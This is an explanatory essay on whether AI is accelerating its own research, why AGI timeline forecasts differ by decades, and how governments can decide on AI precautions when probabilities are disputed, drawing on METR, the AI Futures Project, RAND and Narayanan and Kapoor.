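Whitfill and his co-authors partly tested this by adding human researchers to the second equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from 3.3x a year to about 1.8x (half the rate on a logarithmic scale), AI would have to add enough labour for the combined research labour of people and AI to grow about 5.5x a year, instead of 1.6x, to keep horizons on their old trend.

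AI labour could grow that fast, but it runs on chips, and both human and AI researchers need more chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Better researchers can waste fewer experiments and run more of them on small models, but Gundlach's team found that many improvements show their full value only at large scale. Nobody has yet measured well how far research labour can replace experimental compute, and Cunningham's team describes the main attempt as inconclusive.

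They instead worked out how strong the feedback from AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate with no growth in chips or staff. That happens if the following product is greater than 1:

Return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability

The first factor is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The middle factor must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham's team estimated 9%, based on engineers' reported gains since the launch of coding agents.

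At 9%, the product is about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6%, then a further 0.35% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI research then greatly amplifies progress, but the progress still depends on growth in chips and staff. If both grew at half their former rates, algorithmic progress would eventually halve as well. Whitfill's rule can therefore survive a large contribution from AI researchers, as long as the product stays below 1. (Whitfill is also a co-author of the later paper, so the two are not fully independent.)

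The estimate is too uncertain to show that it does. Cunningham's team also cites an estimate that algorithmic progress from all sources is 10x a year. Using 10x instead of 3x, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew by more than about 3.8x a year, the threshold would be back above 9%. Cunningham's team also thinks the 9% has been rising.

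Acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%. Even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%, so further progress has to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results easily.

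### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI research is already speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

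Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Even if slower compute growth then halved that pace, Anthropic's models would still improve at about 85% of the old rate.

Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much less clear without Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers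 go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress that is only about twice as fast suggests that they overestimated their gains or that something besides labour, such as compute for experiments, was limiting the research. A survey at OpenAI supports a lower value for AI assistance. Researchers there said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. By that valuation, the agents were worth about as much as 43% more compute (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), which is roughly three months of growth at 4x a year.

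METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would block further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times as it learned more. Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year in 2026, so its acceleration is evidence that AI researchers can speed up progress when compute is growing quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they could make up for slower compute growth.

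## Forecasters who share the data and differ by twenty years

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR released its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update to its forecasts. The forecasters who wrote the update all now expected AI to be able to replace an AI company's human researchers during 2027. In a survey six months earlier, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. METR's report explains little of this gap, because the group's leading forecasters had expected AI to automate coding by 2028 or 2030 even before the survey. Both sides could see the same public figures for chips, training runs and time horizons.

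### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI automates all coding in early 2027 and leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors included numerical predictions so they could check how closely events followed the scenario.

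Their current forecasting model projects growth in chips and research staff, converts this into effective compute, and estimates how much effective compute an "automated coder" requires. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research. Hardware data helps project the growth but provides little information about how much effective compute an automated coder requires. They wrote in early 2026 that most of their uncertainty was about how much ability a given amount of compute would produce.

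Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the requirement in three ways, using METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift". Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and the authors trust it most. Kokotajlo put it at 2x in August 2026. He expected the excess over 1x to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

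log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

This version of the calculation contains no chip figures, and hardware affects it only by helping to keep the doubling time at five months. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4x in an April survey. The calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04x and autumn 2027 if it starts from 4x.

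The authors also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the world had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used that figure to project an automated coder in 2028. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, and counting all 15 equally raised the figure to 75%, which suggests that compute had kept closer to the scenario than other things had.

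By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It had dropped some older predictions from the grading, so the higher estimate doesn't by itself show that progress had sped up. Continuing at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an automated coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. They inferred from the report that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or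 beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at under 4%. Among the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months away.

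Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 and deserve more weight. A model under which the present was so unlikely probably has a faulty assumption, and selecting the few simulations that fit doesn't correct it. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

### The panel's median of 2050

The other forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

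- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute then asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

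The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Given an 80% chance that it does, the forecast implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and even odds by about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but a 20% chance within 13 years still means the panel takes early AGI seriously.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run rate but is slower than its newer estimates of three to four months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

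The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two answers together imply that each doubling will soon take two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

Other forecasts have been too cautious as well. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. These results are a good reason to expect faster progress over the next year or two than the panel does. They are weaker evidence about 2050, because AGI requires abilities that the scored predictions may not have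 covered.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Some large differences between forecasts arise because forecasters define AGI differently. In early 2026, users' median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033, but the platform's criteria were easier to meet than many common definitions, according to Sarma and colleagues at RAND.

Differing definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. The AI Futures Project has the earlier date even though it sets a higher standard for skill. It gives roughly even odds that AI will match the very best experts before 2028, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional.

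The panel's definition is stricter about cost, but that may not add much time. Suppose the first AI with the necessary skills costs 50 times as much as a person. If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, it would meet the panel's limit within 12 to 17 months. Waiting for commercial release and for the panellists to agree could add a few more years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a panellist who expects a long pause could give a later date without disagreeing about the technology. But the pause would have to be unusually long to account for most of the remaining gap.

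Sarma and colleagues similarly find that, across the field as a whole, substantial disagreement remains when people share the same definitions and information, even if they have similar training and work in the same organisation. Their report reviews other people's work, so the examples behind this finding matter more than the finding itself.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected, according to its post on Longterm Wiki. Kokotajlo and Lifland built their model together, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028 and Lifland expected one in mid-2030. In an earlier forecasting tournament that Sarma's team describes, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured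 discussion.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all questions in an earlier round of the panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If "variation" here means variance, a single expert's range is about 30% narrower than the group's (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). For example, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

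### What more compute will buy

Forecasters who agree on the definition can still expect different returns from compute. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year at 80% success, down from his earlier estimate of three years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so Mythos Preview's time horizon of 3.1 hours would have to double 9.3 times to reach it.

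Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes four months. Later doublings will come faster if they need less compute than earlier ones, and more slowly if they need more. The table counts from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model.

| Each doubling takes | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 25 months | Spring 2028 |
| The same time | 37 months | Spring 2029 |
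| 10% more time than the one before | 57 months | End of 2030 |
| 20% more time than the one before | 90 months | Autumn 2033 |

These small differences move the date by more than five years, and the measurements are too few and noisy to show which row is right. METR's tasks also become unreliable above 16 hours, far short of a one-year horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved away from relying on time horizons partly because people disagreed so strongly about this question.

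Forecasters also disagree about how much AI progress will slow when spending slows. In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of about a year at most. Whitfill's team found that slower compute growth would delay a one-month time horizon by four years. The calculations use different milestones, but a major reason for the difference is that Whitfill's main model leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

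A slowdown also makes late dates more uncertain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that evidence for a later date could leave it less confident, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in the distant future. Each remaining step then takes longer, and the possible dates spread over more years.

Because of these disagreements, a new hardware figure can push two forecasts in opposite directions. Two forecasters in late 2026 might both expect human-level AI in ten years. They might also agree that the leading developer's compute has grown 4x a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) for the past two years and will grow 2.5x a year (0.4 orders of magnitude) from now on.

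The threshold forecaster thinks human-level AI needs a fixed amount of compute, four orders of magnitude more than the developer has today. The trend forecaster tracks ability, which has risen six points a year on some scale and has 40 points to go. This forecaster attributes all of the rise to growth in compute. Then a leaked document shows that the developer's compute actually grew tenfold, or one order of magnitude, each year.

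- **Threshold forecaster:** After two years of faster growth, today's compute is 0.8 orders of magnitude higher than expected. The remaining 3.2 will take 3.2 ÷ 0.4 = 8 years.
- **Trend forecaster:** Six points a year took one order of magnitude instead of 0.6, so each order of magnitude buys six points instead of ten. Future progress will be 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points a year, and the remaining 40 points will take about 17 years.

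Both forecasts started at 2036, but one moves to 2034 and the other to 2043. The trend forecaster reasons as Garfinkel did about OpenAI's 2018 chart. Both calculations are correct, and no one can tell from the leaked figure whether human-level AI depends on a threshold.

### Past failures and slow adoption

People who have studied old AI forecasts often distrust new ones. The panel's median of 2050 was 24 years ahead, which fits the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found in older predictions. But according to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus users moved their median from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven. If forecasters were only repeating a habit, the wait would have stayed about the same.

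Forecasters also differ in how far they trust their own models. The AI Futures Project's August model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment for *AI 2027*, choosing 2030 instead of the model's median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. In August, he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

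Views about adoption matter most for forecasts of AI's effect on society. American manufacturing took two to four decades to see sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, according to research that Sarma's team cites. If AI had the necessary abilities in 2030 and followed the same path, the gains would appear between 2050 and 2070. People who expect faster adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory or hospital around AI.

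When asked separately about AI's impact, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would be about as important as electricity by 2040 and a 35% chance that it would be more important. The median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so many panellists seem to expect AI to have a very large impact without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

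### What would change their minds

Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In April 2026, he moved his date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One participant in an online discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved their forecast slightly later after checking their own numbers more carefully.

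The panel's forecasts changed less. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question about AI's impact nine months earlier, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast on a ten-level scale, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Reactions to METR's report varied partly because people had different expectations. According to Zvi, researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was not surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

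The AI Futures Project has described what would count against its forecasts. Kokotajlo compares events with the scenario and moves his dates later if the world falls behind it. The group also gives some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, and said that if none of them expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Halstead thinks coding uplift could slow if AI's judgement and reliability improve more slowly than its technical skill.

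Naam, a sceptic, wants forecasters to rely on records of real work at OpenAI and Google instead of METR's tasks. By that reasoning, he should expect faster progress if time horizons on real work began to grow as quickly as they do on METR's tasks. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies.

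More open data could narrow the dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR and is alarmed by the findings, also called for far more and better concrete evidence.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters saw the same hypothetical results from tests of AI research ability and predicted what would follow. METR ran the survey because people disagreed so much about what such results would mean.

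Sarma and colleagues suggest evidence that could settle some of the disagreement. They would test whether more compute is enough for AGI by checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning. They would judge how fast progress could become by tracking the share of AI research that AI does and whether the research itself speeds up. They expect the dispute about adoption to be harder to resolve, since the spread of today's systems may be a poor guide to the spread of much more capable ones.

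Larger training runs could test these forecasts, but the results may come too late to help. If training costs grow 3.5x a year from Grok 4's $500 million, the first $10 billion run will happen around the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that by then AI will already have surpassed the researchers who would interpret the results.

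## Deciding what to do when the probability is disputed

Governments and AI companies have to make some decisions before forecasters agree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to severe harm. The nations at the Bletchley AI Safety Summit commissioned the report series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The first edition, from January 2025, described the same dilemma and warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make a late response impossible.

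The 2026 edition reviews the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to plan for several possible futures instead of one date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should become better at absorbing harm, whatever AI turns out to do.

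### When the probability matters

A standard way to judge a measure is to compare its expected benefit with its cost:

Prepare if: probability of harm × share of harm averted × size of harm > cost

Suppose a danger, if real, would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a measure would avert a tenth of that, or 100 units. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 1%. If it costs 30, the chance has to be above 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both take the measure if it costs 1 unit, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about the probability first. If it costs 30, only the second person should take it.

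OpenAI's 2018 argument for early preparation works well for cheap measures but, without a figure for the probability, can't justify expensive ones.

Published estimates of extinction risk are even further apart than 5% and 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By the rule above, the expert would pay up to 3 units for the measure and the superforecaster only 0.38, so they would disagree even about the one that costs 1. Everyone would agree to pay for a measure only if it is worth its cost at the lowest estimate.

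People can also disagree about the share of harm averted, which may be negative. If a restriction made the harm 5% worse, its expected benefit at a 50% probability would be −25 units, before counting its cost. A higher probability would then make the restriction look worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think many restrictions on AI would make the harm worse, so persuading them that the danger is more likely would not win their support for those restrictions.

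### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a reliable model, as astronomers have for asteroids. Nobody has either for extinction caused by AI. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain don't provide either, because they rest on weak assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

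That leaves personal judgement, and a good forecasting record isn't enough reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold.

If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the 1% floor affects only one forecast in 100, and it lowers the cautious forecaster's logarithmic score on that forecast by at most about 0.01 points. The average difference between the two forecasters is therefore about 0.0001 points per forecast, while chance moves each score by about 0.3 points. Telling them apart would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

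Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that governments should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They therefore ask for more evidence from people who want restrictions than from people who oppose them. But they accept forecasts of AI milestones, which researchers can check, as a guide to less drastic policies.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that governments already face the same problem with nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project sees no sharp difference between such estimates and those for AI, though it accepts that AI is the harder case.

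The AI Futures Project also uses COVID-19 as an example. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the virus's growth and expected a pandemic, while others doubted it because pandemics are rare. The AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on the best available judgement instead of treating uncertainty as evidence of safety. The example shows that evidence can arrive after the best time to act, but a single case can't establish how often such alarms are justified. The AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet.

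A reader of the 2024 essay made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts can supplement scenario planning and let people check who has been right about AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a published figure of 3% rests on much less evidence than a 3% risk in car insurance. But a government that declines to act is also making a judgement about probability, even if it never states one. Rough estimates can still help separate measures that are worth their cost from those that aren't. If people's estimates run from 0.5% to 50%, they should all support the measure in the example at a cost of 0.1 units and all reject it at a cost of 80. Their estimates can lead to different decisions only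 at costs in between.

### Waiting for better evidence

The rule assumes that a government must act now or not at all, but governments can often wait and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a choice can't be undone. Their example was developing a natural area, which a country can allow later but can't reverse.

Waiting also makes the response less effective if it takes a long time to set up. Suppose the 30-unit measure averts 100 units of harm if a government takes it now, but only 50 if it waits for a clear warning before starting. Spending 1 unit now on staff, monitoring and plans would keep the later response fully effective. For the moment, assume the warning always comes in time and is never false. The table gives each plan's benefit minus its cost, compared with doing nothing.

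| Plan | Danger is real | Danger isn't real | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full measure now | +70 | −30 | −25 | +20 |
| Wait unprepared, respond to a warning | +20 | 0 | +1 | +10 |
| Prepare now, respond to a warning | +69 | −1 | +2.5 | +34 |

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real and someone who thinks there is a 50% chance disagree about whether to take the full measure now, but both do best by preparing and waiting. Preparing wastes little if the danger is not real, and it preserves most of the benefit of acting early if it is.

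This agreement depends on how likely a timely warning is. If the chance of getting one when the danger is real is below 60%, the person who puts the probability of danger at 50% should take the full measure now. People who expect AI to speed up its own development are less willing to wait, partly because they think the decisive change could happen quickly, inside a company that outsiders can't observe, so a warning might not come in time.

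False alarms matter more to the person at 5% than to the person at 50%. If a harmless situation has a 9% chance of setting off the alarm, preparing and waiting is worth about zero to the person at 5%, because that person expects nearly two-thirds of alarms to be false and each one would trigger a 30-unit response. The person at 50% would still value the plan at almost 33 units. More people may therefore support a plan if its tests improve, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

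Some kinds of preparation have long lead times. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages before activating most economic support. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration, so they advise building that capacity in advance. If AI replaced workers suddenly, a government that had waited to build this capacity would have little support to activate.

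Irreversibility is a reason for caution about both AI and policy. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't recall the copies. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, warns that emergency controls on AI could become a permanent expansion of government power. But in one of their own examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to private messages, and court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. Policymakers can reverse some bad rules, although those rules harm people in the meantime.

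### Precaution and worst-case reasoning

The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy, is an older answer to disputed evidence. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is not fully certain. This is compatible with the decision rule, since a measure can be worth its cost at a probability well below certainty. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to show first that it is safe.

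The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. Withholding an AI model that finds software flaws may stop some criminals from using it, but may also leave hospitals and power companies without a tool for fixing their systems. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

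In a 2015 book on the principle, the philosopher Daniel Steel replied that precaution should apply to the remedy as well as the original danger. If the evidence that a ban could cause a catastrophe meets the same standard as the evidence used to support the ban, the principle doesn't recommend it. This avoids the contradiction as long as at least one option passes this test. It also means that supporters of a restriction on AI have to examine the restriction's dangers as carefully as AI's.

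Sunstein accepted a narrower principle, that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it can make sense to use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1975 that this rule can give strange results in ordinary life. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash.

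Maximin gives a similarly extreme answer in the table. Every plan's worst outcome occurs when the danger is real, and the full measure does best there, at +70 against +69. Maximin therefore selects the full measure, which means spending 30 units now to gain one extra unit in the worst case. It would select the same plan even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on conditions set out by John Rawls to defend a limited use of maximin. The rule applies when there are no reliable probabilities, the other options risk unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Gardiner also limited the rule to realistic outcomes. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that nobody has reliable probabilities for it. But people who expect AI to bring large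 medical and economic benefits care a great deal about giving them up, so they have good reason to reject maximin.

A less extreme method is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. In the table, taking the full measure now has a maximum regret of 30, which occurs if the danger isn't real. The maximum regret is 50 for waiting unprepared and only 1 for preparing. The method therefore favours preparing, and it doesn't require any probabilities. RAND researchers have long used regret to plan for uncertain futures.

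But the answer depends on which futures the planners consider. If they add one in which the danger is real and comes without warning, preparing has a regret of 71, and the full measure now has the lowest maximum regret, 30. Deciding whether that future is plausible enough to include still requires a judgement about probability.

### Very small chances of enormous harm

The decision rule has its own problem with extreme cases. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance equals 800,000. If the calculation also counts the value of every possible future life, almost any probability above zero could justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. In a 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger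 without a weapon exploits such reasoning by persuading Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for the promise of a sufficiently large reward later.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the cut-off is arbitrary and small risks add up. A government that ignored 10,000 separate one-in-a-million risks would be ignoring a combined risk of about 1%. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found that any consistent way of ranking options must either let tiny chances of huge gains outweigh nearly everything, or sometimes reject an enormous gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk.

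Another reply applies the same reasoning to the proposed remedy. If a restriction has even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by concentrating power in a few hands, that chance also gets multiplied by an enormous harm. The two expected harms may cancel, or either may be larger, so the calculation gives no clear answer until someone finds evidence that one chance is larger.

The worry about tiny probabilities applies less directly to people who put the danger at 3% or 50%. They would take precautions against a risk of that size in any other field, without appealing to infinite value. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has shown the true figure to be that high. This is a good objection to the evidence, but it doesn't show that concern about AI depends on a Pascal-style argument.

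### RAND's plan: prepare for scenarios and reassess

Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of AGI to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without agreeing on how likely either is. By the same reasoning, governments should look for AI scenarios that are plausible, would have grave consequences and lack adequate preparation.

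The scenario method still requires a judgement about probability, because planners have to decide which scenarios are plausible, but it makes that judgement easier. Forecasters who disagree about whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 10% or 60% can agree that there should be a plan for it. The method is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on that plan compared with others.

Sarma's team gives arguments for and against the common claim that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives early, governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives late, they will still have useful experts and tests. But early regulation can favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage an unknowable amount of research. Taken to extremes, the claim could justify almost any spending on safety. In the table above, unnecessary action also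 has a cost, which is 1 unit for preparing and 30 for the full measure if the danger isn't real.

Their solution is to sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. Governments that adopt either of these last two policies should state their assumption about timing and plan to revisit it.

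When to act also depends on the type of policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. They advise assuming the earlier of the plausible dates for these measures. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

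They also suggest events that should prompt a review of longer forecasts, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these events to trigger action automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and other striking milestones without causing dramatic changes in policy, and people disagree about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it. Without automatic triggers, false alarms do less harm, but a government can also review the evidence and then do nothing. Some laws and company policies instead require certain actions once a threshold is reached.

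### Narayanan and Kapoor's plan: build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the aim as reacting quickly to effects nobody foresaw, without relying on "the false comfort of prediction". This approach depends less on forecasts than RAND's plan, which uses them to choose scenarios.

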